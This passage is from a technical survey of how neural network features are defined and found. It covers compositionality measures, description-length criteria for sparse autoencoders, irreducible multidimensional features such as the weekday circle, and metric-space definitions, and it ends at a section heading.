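The composition function therefore plays the same role as the decoder in a probe, and leaving it unrestricted causes the same problem. Andreas proves that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function always achieves zero error, because it can look up the right vector for each pair of parts. Anyone applying the measure has to choose a restricted family of functions in advance. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), for instance, splits phrases according to their syntax and searches a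 chosen family for the function that best predicts a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts.

Addition is a natural choice, but it ignores order, so it can't distinguish a green square next to a blue triangle from a green triangle next to a blue square. For such cases Andreas uses $A\theta+B\theta'$, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two parts' vectors and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are learned along with them. The result is still a sum of separate contributions from each part, and the only change is that a part's contribution can depend on its position.

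The error tended to be lower for two-word phrases whose meaning people rated as following more closely from the words, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. A single error value is harder to interpret, because some representations are easier to reconstruct from any parts. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones, a baseline similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

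### Predicting unseen combinations

A more practical test is to withhold some combinations and predict them from the others. In the additive code, the vector for a blue egg has to be

$$a(\text{red egg})+a(\text{blue cube})-a(\text{red cube})=(3,4)+(3,2)-(1,2)=(5,4),$$

which is correct. With ten two-valued features, eleven well-chosen states determine an additive code and predict the other 1,013. A lookup table predicts nothing about a state that isn't in it. The same is true of Andreas's unrestricted composition function, so this test catches the trivial solution that reconstruction error alone would accept.

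Neuroscientists run a related test by training a decoder under one condition and applying it under another. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* trained a linear decoder to identify a task's context from activity in trials with one pair of colours, then tested it on trials with a different pair. By the end of learning, the decoder worked across both pairs. Individual neurons' selectivity for context also became more consistent across the two pairs, with the correlation rising from −0.15 at the start of learning to 0.37 at the end.

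Transferring a decoder is a stricter test than asking whether a code is composed, though. A probe trained on the cubes in the quarter-turn code would use the first coordinate, which is −1 for both eggs, so it could not tell them apart. In the half-turn code, it would rank the red egg above the blue one. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* reports a case resembling the half turn. The researchers trained a decoder to tell left from right from activity related to a participant's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the participant had chosen, and 0.32 on that of the other prey. A score that far below chance means that the code is systematically reversed, so the codes for the participant's own position and the other prey's position are related even though the decoder does not transfer between them.

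A system's performance on new combinations is even weaker evidence. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects in a made-up language and a listener recovers the objects from the description. A third of the combinations never appeared in training. Languages with lower reconstruction error had a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new combinations (r = 0.50). But they also tended to earn less reward overall (r = 0.57), largely because many of them were trivial. For example, a speaker that always sends the same message has a language with zero reconstruction error. Low error also wasn't necessary for doing well on new combinations, since a language with an error of 4.30 scored 0.61 on them, while one with an error of 2.96 scored 0.59.

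### A ratio of description lengths

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, try to exclude trivial codes and to avoid choosing a composition function in advance. Their measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Let $Z$ be the list of a network's activation vectors on a sample of inputs. They assume that the shortest program for $Z$ describes each vector by a "sentence", a sequence of symbols from a finite vocabulary. These aren't sentences in any human language but whatever symbols compress the vectors best. The program has four parts, whose lengths add up:

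$$K(Z)=K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f).$$

Here $W$ is the set of sentences and $p_w$ is a probability distribution that allows common sentences to have short codes. The function $f$ turns a sentence into a vector, and the last term is the cost of correcting its errors. The compositionality of the representation is

$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}.$$

The measure is high if the vectors take many bits to describe but a simple rule accurately produces them from their sentences. Its lowest value is 1.

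For example, take 10,000 inputs with the ten two-valued features, where all combinations are equally likely and each vector has 100 numbers of 16 bits. Each input's sentence takes 10 bits, so the sentences take 100,000 bits in total. The function $f$ takes about 32,000 bits for an additive code with 20 vectors and about 1.64 million bits for a lookup table. Ignoring the small remaining terms, the additive code scores 4.1 and the lookup table scores 1.06. A code that gives every input the same vector needs no sentences and scores 1. The measure therefore gives low scores to the trivial languages that have zero reconstruction error.

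This definition requires only that $f$ be simple, so it can drop one-dimensionality, additivity and intensity scaling together. A rotation could also qualify if many inputs share it. Elmoznino and colleagues treat such regularities as symmetries: if changing a word always changes the vector in the same way, $f$ has to encode that change only once. Adding a fixed vector is the simplest case. The parts come out of the compression, so the researcher doesn't have to supply them, but they must be discrete. A temperature that varies smoothly along a curve would score poorly, because a finite vocabulary can only approximate it and the corrections would be long. Elmoznino and colleagues think a version with continuous parts may be possible.

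The measure also depends on sample size, because the program describes $f$ once but includes a sentence and a correction for every input. If each vector in the example also needed 100 bits of correction, the additive code would score 1.10 and the lookup table 1.04 for 10,000 inputs. For ten million inputs, both would score 1.10, and the measure would no longer distinguish them. This problem is less serious when the number of possible combinations far exceeds the sample, as it does for text, because the table then grows along with the data.

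Elmoznino and colleagues computed $C(Z)$ only for synthetic representations whose generating program they knew. For trained networks, they used a version of the measure that takes the sentences as given, and estimated lengths with the online coding that Voita and Titov applied to probes. In one experiment, networks learned to communicate about objects. Under ordinary training, their language scored 1, meaning that the relation between messages and objects was completely arbitrary. The score rose when the experimenters periodically reset the networks and retrained them on the previous generation's messages. These results support the measure as a description of languages, but they don't show that it can be used to find the parts of an unknown activation space.

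A follow-up by several of the same researchers shifts the question from how composed an object is to where its composition appears. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, divide an object $x$ into parts $x_a$ and $x_b$ and find the best compressed model of each, $m_{x_a}$ and $m_{x_b}$, and of the whole, $m_x$. The new structure in the whole is

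$$K(m_x\mid m_{x_a},m_{x_b}),$$

the information needed to describe the whole's model when the models of the parts are known. Their main analogy is a library of computer functions. A block of code that occurs once in each of two programs isn't worth turning into a function in either program alone, but it may be worth it when the programs are combined. If the second program only uses functions that the first already defines, or if the programs are unrelated, combining them adds nothing new. On this view, something becomes a part by being reused.

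The 2026 definition still depends on how the researcher divides the object. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the natural division maximises the total amount of new structure, but they leave the question open. They tested the idea by generating strings and images. Strings optimised for new structure at several scales needed fewer rules than strings optimised for structure alone, but had more deeply nested patterns.

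### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Compression can also help to choose between SAEs, which usually requires balancing reconstruction error against the number of active dictionary entries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that reconstruct the activations equally well. If $L_0$ of the $D$ entries are active and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per input is at most about

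$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

Having fewer active entries usually requires a larger dictionary, so it takes more bits to identify each one that is active. A typical SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, an SAE could have an entry for every possible 128-token text, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds, and the formula gives about 2,006. The typical SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and unlike the alternatives it only approximately reconstructs the activations.

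They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. The entries in small dictionaries were small fragments or diffuse patterns, while those in very large dictionaries looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its entries resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

The criterion also determines when "A and B" should have its own entry alongside A and B. Adding this entry always reduces the average number of active entries, because one entry replaces two whenever both features are present, but its effect on description length depends on how often that happens. Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, describing which are present takes 0.938 bits with two entries and 0.954 with three, so the extra entry makes the description longer. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, the third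 entry shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits.

However, these bit counts leave out the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues set aside because a sender transmits it only once. This makes lookup tables harder to detect. With ten independent features, each equally likely to be on or off, an SAE with one entry per feature needs 10 bits per input. An SAE with one entry for each of the 1,024 states needs about 11.4 bits, only slightly more, although its dictionary is about 100 times as large.

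Ayonrinde and colleagues change which vectors count as features but deliberately keep the assumption that features add. They require that a person be able to understand each feature separately and understand a set of features by combining the separate explanations. SAEs with ordinary linear decoders and some hierarchical SAEs meet this condition, but a code in which shape rotates colour does not.

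### SAEs of different sizes

If SAEs recovered a network's real parts, the features they find should eventually stop changing as the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The paper compares eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

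Researchers tested completeness by transferring entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had been missing something. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other entries were finer or combined versions of ones the smaller SAE already had.

To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of one of the larger SAEs. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and described each vector using about four of them. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. In a sample of 1,000 vectors, a language model that saw only the descriptions of the parts picked the right vector from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

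The results are good evidence that many entries in large SAEs aren't atomic, but not that their parts are atomic. The second SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the dictionary vectors and, like any SAE, could describe them only as sums. Leask and colleagues, who studied two language models, are uncertain whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

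Even at a fixed size, SAEs don't find a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly explain this. The features that recur across runs account for most of the performance in reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little individual effect, but they seem to reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs and that each SAE divides differently. If so, the reproducible unit may sometimes be a plane or a larger subspace, which an SAE has to break into directions.

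### Two, four or twenty features

An example that interpretability researchers have discussed shows that the difficulty isn't specific to SAEs. Suppose a vision model has to identify blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and a researcher examines it on twenty images. One layer represents whether an object is red or blue and whether it is a cube or an egg, along with less important details, such as whether the surface is furry or slightly translucent. The next layer uses the color and shape to choose a word.

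The obvious description has two features, colour and shape. A description with four features, one for each kind of object, predicts the model's answers equally well. A description with twenty features, one for each image, does too, and it also captures the minor details exactly. A wider SAE might well move from the first description to the second and then to the third, since each step makes the features sparser or the reconstruction better.

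By description length, the two-feature version is only slightly better than the four-feature one, because an additive code for the four objects needs three vectors instead of four. The twenty-feature version needs twenty vectors and grows with each new image, but it can still be the shortest if the small details vary so much that correcting for them takes nearly as much space as listing each vector. The three descriptions differ more in what they can predict. Only the two-feature description could predict the vector for a red egg from the other three objects, and the twenty-feature description makes no prediction for a new image. The larger descriptions can still be useful. For instance, knowing that a model treats all red cubes alike may be enough to check its behaviour.

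### Limits of the compression criterion

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, but any compression method gives an upper bound on it. These bounds are less helpful for $C(Z)$, which is a ratio, because dividing one upper bound by another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the result. Elmoznino and colleagues likewise describe the practical version of their 2026 measure as dependent on the coding method, not as a bound on the theoretical quantity.

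Description length also depends on the language of the description. Changing from one universal programming language to another changes $K$ by at most a constant, which is negligible for a large dataset but can easily decide a close comparison. Leask and colleagues give an example where the comparison is close, in which three colours are combined with three shapes. A small SAE might have six entries, two of them active for each object, while a larger one has nine entries and one active. If all combinations are equally likely and the code treats entries as independent, the small SAE takes 5.5 bits per object and the large one 4.5, so the description with nine features is shorter. A code that uses the fact that each object has exactly one colour and one shape takes 3.2 bits for either SAE.

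The seven days of the week, arranged on a circle, need only three vectors, one for the centre and two for the plane, while seven unrelated points need seven. The criterion therefore distinguishes a circle from an arbitrary set of points. It distinguishes the weekend from Monday, Wednesday and Friday less clearly. Specifying one of the 42 unbroken runs of days takes 5.4 bits, and specifying any set of days except none or all of them takes 7.0. A different description language could cancel this saving of 1.6 bits. "Weekend" would qualify more clearly as a feature if the network reused the same weekend component in many contexts.

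Even a perfect compressor might find parts that the network doesn't use. In the egg-and-cube example, the next layer might have one neuron for each of the four kinds of object and treat them as separate cases, even though the activations form an exact parallelogram. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation tends to find features that explain their statistics, not the features that the model computes with. A commenter replied that it should be possible to notice that a space divides into independent parts without looking at later layers. The author agreed, but answered that this structure doesn't show that the model uses it, and conceded that the argument isn't conclusive. Training might favour codes whose parts later layers can use, in which case the shortest description would often be the right one. Whether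 it is right still has to be checked against the later layers.

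## Multidimensional features and the test of irreducibility

Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that some features are planes or larger subspaces. If so, a definition can't require features to be one-dimensional, but it may still keep the rest of the LRH. Two proposals from 2024 try to drop only one-dimensionality, and both keep additivity.

### Linearity without one-dimensionality

Chris Olah begins his note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) by correcting *Toy Models of Superposition*. He thinks its definition of linear representation confused two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He reserves the name "linear representation" for the second claim, which has two parts, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling".

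We can write his version by letting a feature's direction depend on its value:

$$a(x)=\sum_i z_i(x)\,w_i\big(\theta_i(x)\big).$$

Here $z_i\ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its value, such as which day of the week the text mentions. As $\theta_i$ varies, $w_i(\theta_i)$ traces a curve or surface. If a feature has only one value, $w_i$ is fixed and the formula reduces to the original.

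Intensity scaling strongly constrains the shape of the feature. Suppose the days lie on a circle with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Then (1.24, 1.56) has to represent a stronger Tuesday, and only a change of direction can turn Tuesday into Wednesday. Every value therefore has its own ray from zero, and the rays form a cone that shrinks to a point as the feature gets weaker. (A constant added to all activation vectors can move the tip of the cone away from zero.) Additivity is easier to satisfy because it is enough for the cone to be orthogonal, or almost orthogonal, to the other features.

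Olah considers these two properties much more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods need little change to handle features with several dimensions, but if features don't add and scale, researchers have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights. He also argues that most of the evidence for the LRH supports his version just as well. A probe or steering experiment usually targets one value chosen in advance, and "Tuesday" is a single ray even if the days form a circle. Such experiments therefore can't show whether the ray is part of a multidimensional feature.

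Olah considers adding approximate linear readout as a third condition, but is unsure how to formalise it or whether it belongs in the definition. Linear readout is difficult because neighbouring points on a curve have nearly parallel vectors, so a readout for one also responds to the others. No linear readout could therefore recover "Monday" accurately from an exact circle. Olah suspects that networks bend such curves into extra dimensions to push neighbours apart. If so, the variation left out of a plot that shows a clean circle might be useful structure that looks like noise.

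It is still unclear what makes a circle one feature. Every point in a plane is a sum of two coordinates, so a two-dimensional feature could equally be two one-dimensional features that always occur together. Choosing rays instead of axes doesn't help, because there are infinitely many rays and none is privileged. Olah tentatively suggests looking for continuity. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single multidimensional feature. He also asks whether some set of axes might be a particularly natural description. He says he isn't confident that any of these definitions will last.

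### Reducible and irreducible features

Olah was responding to a 2024 paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* uses a statistical criterion instead of continuity. It defines a $d$-dimensional feature as a function $f$ from some of the possible inputs to lists of $d$ numbers. The feature is active on those inputs and undefined on the rest. For example, a function that gives each integer token its value is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on integers. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Over a body of text, a feature's values form a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and the criterion concerns the probability distribution of these points.

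A feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ divide its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$,

$$Rf+c=\begin{pmatrix}a\\ b\end{pmatrix},$$

that meet at least one of two conditions:

- The distribution is separable, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Knowing one group then gives no information about the other.
- The distribution is a mixture, so that $p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$ with $0<w<1$, where the two parts don't overlap. The symbol $\delta(b)$ means that all the probability in the first part is at $b=0$.

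A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues introduced separability to exclude pairs such as latitude and longitude, which always occur together in place names but describe different things. The mixture condition excludes collections of alternatives, such as breeds of dog. A distribution in a plane is a mixture if some straight line contains part but not all of its probability.

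Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two measures of degree. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups over all allowed rotations:

$$S(f)=\min_R I(a;b).$$

A value of zero means that the feature is separable. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band:

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;\mathbb P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big).$$

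The vector $v$ and the number $c$ set the band's direction and position. The square root makes the band's width proportional to the typical distance of the points from its centre line. A high mixture index suggests a mixture, so a good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

### Four clouds of points

The table applies the definition to four distributions in a plane. The one-hot code gives each of three equally common breeds its own axis, which places the three at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The last column uses ε = 0.1, as Engels and colleagues did.

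| Distribution | Strict verdict | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Reducible (separable) | 0 | 8.0% |
| One-hot code, three breeds | Reducible (mixture) | 0.92 | 66.7% |
| Uniform circle | Irreducible | Infinite | 21.9% |
| Seven exact points on a circle | Reducible (mixture) | 1.95 | 28.6% |

We can always rotate a Gaussian cloud so that its axes are independent, even if the original coordinates are correlated. For example, if height and weight follow a correlated Gaussian distribution, the independent axes are combinations of the two, such as overall size.

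In the one-hot code, a line through two of the three corners contains two thirds of the probability, so the distribution is a mixture. The uniform circle is the clearest case of an irreducible feature. A line crosses it at no more than two points, which have zero probability, so the distribution isn't a mixture. Its coordinates also aren't independent at any rotation, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

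The days of the week correspond to the case of seven exact points on a circle. A line through any two of the points contains 2/7 of the probability and misses the other five points, so the distribution is a mixture with $w=2/7$. By the strict definition, it is therefore reducible, for the same reason as the three breeds. It is still reducible if the days vary in strength, because each day then occupies a segment of its ray, and the line along that ray contains 1/7 of the probability.

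Engels and colleagues also describe the mixture condition in words, as two features that can't be active at the same time. This is stricter than their formula, and under it the weekdays would not count as a mixture, because a mixture's points would have to lie on two perpendicular lines, which can hold at most four of the seven. But they explain in their appendix that an irreducible feature should fill its plane, with no region where the probability is concentrated, and seven points clearly do not.

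The strict verdict also changes if we add the slightest random scatter to the points, because then no line contains any probability and the weekdays become irreducible. Real activations have such scatter, so we have to judge the weekdays by the two indices, which have no cut-off. By the mixture index, the seven points are much closer to the circle than to the triangle. But Engels and colleagues describe one of their synthetic distributions as probably a mixture at 25.9%, which is lower than the value for the seven points. They also label that distribution irreducible in the same figure.

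### Superposition with planes

Engels and colleagues use their definition to revise the superposition hypothesis. In the revised version, an activation vector is

$$a(x)=\sum_i V_i\,f_i(x),$$

where each $f_i$ is an irreducible feature with few dimensions, few features are active at a time, and the matrix $V_i$ places the feature in activation space. The subspaces have to be almost orthogonal, which means that any unit vector from one and any unit vector from another have a dot product of at most δ in size.

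This version drops one-dimensionality and keeps additivity. Unlike Olah's version, it doesn't require intensity scaling, because $f_i$ can trace any shape. For example, the temperature stored as $(z,z^2)$ traces a parabola. If temperature varies continuously, the parabola is irreducible, because every line has probability zero and the coordinates are dependent under every rotation. Temperature would therefore be a two-dimensional feature, even though it has one degree of freedom.

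Engels and colleagues describe their hypothesis as stricter than the original, because a sum of planes is also a sum of directions within those planes. What it adds is a claim about which directions belong together. It also has a cost in capacity. They prove that the number of almost orthogonal subspaces that fit in $d$ dimensions is at least

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\,e^{C\delta^2 d/d_{\max}^2},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of dimensions per feature and $C$ is a constant. This is still exponential in $d$, but doubling $d_{\max}$ divides the exponent by four. Their upper bound is far higher, so the true cost is unknown. If the lower bound is close to the truth, networks have a strong incentive to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

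### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE can find planes indirectly, even though it describes activations as sums of directions. If an SAE had only two entries for an irreducible two-dimensional feature, both would usually have to be active at once, which the training penalises. The SAE will therefore tend to learn many entries in the same plane, each covering a small range of angles. In a toy experiment, an SAE with ten entries spread them around a circle, with no natural choice of directions.

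Their method first clusters dictionary entries that point in similar directions. They then run the SAE on text, keep only the contributions from one cluster, and discard inputs that activate none of its entries. The remaining points estimate the feature's cloud, which they inspect by eye or score with the two indices. On artificial data made from two circles in separate planes, the method recovered both.

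Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 entries from an SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them. Three contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the correct order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions of greatest variation after the first. The first component corresponded to intensity and appeared as the radius of the circle. They therefore suggest that the shape is a cone, as Olah's version of linearity would predict.

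For Mistral 7B, they trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on layer 8. They connected each entry to its two nearest neighbours and removed connections with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but no other features that were obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The day and month clusters also included words for groups of days or months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

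The indices partly agreed with the visual inspection. Engels and colleagues scored every GPT-2 cluster by averaging the indices over several planes and ranked the clusters by $S(1-M_{0.1})$. Days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Combining the indices another way put them 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are useful for narrowing a search, but many clusters that nobody has interpreted score as well as the circles. Engels and colleagues don't know whether those clusters contain features that people can't yet recognise, or whether the method missed other features. A reader commenting on Jake Mendel's 2024 post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* asked whether looking at two-dimensional slices biases the search toward shapes that people can recognise in a plane.

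### Do models compute with the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models 49 calendar problems about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't solve the problems, so having a circle doesn't imply being able to calculate with it. The researchers intervened on the other two models in three steps:

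1. At the token for the starting day, they took the five leading principal components and trained a linear probe to map them onto a circle.
2. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside that plane with its average over all the problems.
3. They ran the remaining layers and compared the scores for the original answer and the answer for the new day.

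Each model underwent 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a problem about the new day. It usually had more effect than transplanting all five components. Since the rest of the vector contained only averages, the circle alone gave later layers enough information to identify the problem's starting day.

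At layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in the plane from the SAE clusters shifted the answers almost as strongly as those with the trained probe, with average score differences of −2.01 and −2.58 respectively. (A negative difference favours the new answer.) When the researchers applied both at layer 6 without retraining, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the probe had essentially no effect (0.029).

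A further experiment at layer 5 moved the activation to a grid of points at various angles and distances from the centre. The results implied that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. This fits intensity scaling, under which changing only the distance should leave the day the same.

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). In a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, they also found circles at the tokens for days and months. But the model combines the starting point and the interval at the last token of the problem, in layer 18, and they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22–25.

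The model seems to do ordinary addition rather than move around a circle of twelve months. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of its internal state from month problems into plain addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. The state also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, which would be the same point on a circle of months because both lead to March.

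The model still adds using circles, but with periods that suit base-10 numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. In layer 18, 28 neurons perform most of this addition, and switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. So the model can take its input from the calendar circles without using them to add. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, on problems that count forward, so Mistral or Llama 3 might work differently.

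### What lies between the days

In most of these experiments, the days form seven clusters with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues' definition doesn't require continuity, but they thought it would strengthen the case for a single feature. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions were closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next, much as Olah's midnight example requires.

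*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interprets them differently. The experiment used phrases with 22 clock times on each day. If the circle represented time continuously, the end of Tuesday would be halfway to Wednesday, about 26° from the centre of Tuesday. The largest shift was 6.30°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the time of day clearly, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the weekday plane.

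Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the shifts affect the model's predictions. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday activation halfway toward a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation equally far along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other.

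Points between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. A test of this used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved inward along one day's ray rather than around the circle, and their distance from the centre fell by 21–27%. Distance from the centre therefore seems to measure how definitely the text specifies a day. This is good evidence for intensity scaling, but it removes another reason for treating the circle as continuous.

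The other evidence for separate days is sensitivity, or how much a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest near the seven days and higher between them, and the low regions extended inward and outward like spokes. Moving around the circle at layer 2 changed the output in steps. This evidence is weaker because the model's scores for weekday names as possible next words contribute a lot to the pattern, and it isn't established that low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model normally produces.

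Context did not fill the gaps either. In natural text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, context mostly moved all seven points together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. This supports additivity, because context's contribution hardly depends on the day.

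The weekday circle is therefore a poor example of a multidimensional feature by Olah's criterion. It looks more like seven one-dimensional features that share a plane and rarely occur together. "Weekend" in Mistral's SAE cluster is a possible exception, since it gives one of the gaps a sensible meaning. However, Gupta and colleagues tested only the names of days. They point out that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because they take only seven values, and they leave continuous properties such as colour to future work.

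### Dependence on data and coordinates

Whether a feature is irreducible depends on the text as well as the network, because the definition applies to the cloud of points that the network produces on that text. Suppose a network stores latitude and longitude along perpendicular axes. If the text mentions places evenly across a rectangular region, the coordinates are independent and the feature is separable. If the text is about towns around the shore of a round lake, the coordinates trace a circle and the feature is irreducible, even though the network is the same.

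Variation in strength can instead make an irreducible feature reducible. Suppose a feature obeys intensity scaling and its value is an angle, with all angles equally likely. If its strength is constant, the cloud is an irreducible circle. But if its strength $r$ has the probability density $r e^{-r^2/2}$, the cloud is exactly a two-dimensional Gaussian, which the definition splits into two independent features. The angle could mean the same thing in both cases, and later layers could use it in the same way. A cone, the shape that Olah's version of linearity predicts, can therefore be reducible or irreducible depending on how often the text expresses the feature strongly.

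A further problem is that the definition allows only rotations and shifts. Suppose two independent features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 along perpendicular axes, so their values fill a square. If we double all lengths along one diagonal and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the network computes the same outputs, but the square becomes a rhombus, with the two features' directions about 53° apart. Under the definition, the pair is now irreducible, because independent coordinates would require a rectangle and no rotation turns this rhombus into one.

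This violates the requirement that a definition be stable across equivalent descriptions. It also fits poorly with the superposition hypothesis, under which features should be almost but not exactly perpendicular. The mixture index doesn't have this problem, because it uses bands in every direction and adjusts their width to the spread of the points. Allowing any invertible linear transformation in the separability test would fix the problem with the rhombus but would also make more features reducible.

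Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and in an appendix they consider an alternative based on interventions. Under this alternative, a subspace represents what matters for a task if copying its contents from one prompt to another always produces the first prompt's output. The subspace is reducible if it splits into two orthogonal subspaces that can do this separately. They decided against this version because it requires choosing a set of prompts in advance, which rules out an open-ended search for features. The statistical definition allows such a search, but a cloud of activations could count as irreducible even if no later layer uses it.

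### The order of the days

Mendel (2024) argues that the notable finding about the days of the week is that they are in order, rather than that they have similar vectors or share a subspace. The superposition hypothesis does not predict this order. Neither does Engels and colleagues' revision of it, which restricts how features combine but not how each feature is arranged internally.

The definition of irreducibility doesn't take into account the order of the days. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days evenly around a circle. If the days are equally common, all 360 produce the same cloud and the same two indices, although only one follows the calendar. Similarly, the pentagon learned by Elhage and colleagues' toy network produces a cloud of five evenly spaced rays when one feature is active at a time, even though its five features are unrelated. Distinguishing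 calendar order from a scrambled week, or from unrelated features packed into a plane, requires comparing distances between the points with distances between the things they represent.

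## Features as metric spaces represented on manifolds

The calendar gives the distances between days of the week. Monday is one day from Tuesday, three from Thursday and, because the week repeats, one from Sunday. A metric space is a set with a distance between every two members that meets three conditions: the distance is zero only from a member to itself, it is the same in both directions, and it is never longer than a detour through a third member. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space.

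On this definition, the feature is the whole week, with its seven values and the distances between them. Modell and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- An atomic feature has a single value, so it can only be present or absent.
- A hierarchical feature has separate values, and the distance between them is measured along the branches of a tree. Two breeds of dog might be two steps apart, through "dog", while a breed of dog and a breed of cat are four steps apart, through "animal".
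- A continuous feature has values that form an interval (years), a circle (hues) or a space with more dimensions.

The definition doesn't mention a network, so it needs a separate account of how a network represents a feature. Modell and colleagues start from a sum over the features present in the input:

$$a(x)=\sum_f \rho_f(x)\,\phi_f\big(z_f(x)\big).$$

Here $\rho_f$ is the feature's strength, $z_f$ is its value, and $\phi_f$ assigns each value a vector of length 1. This is essentially Olah's version of linearity, which drops only the requirement that features be one-dimensional. Modell and colleagues add two hypotheses about $\phi_f$.

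### Matching values to directions

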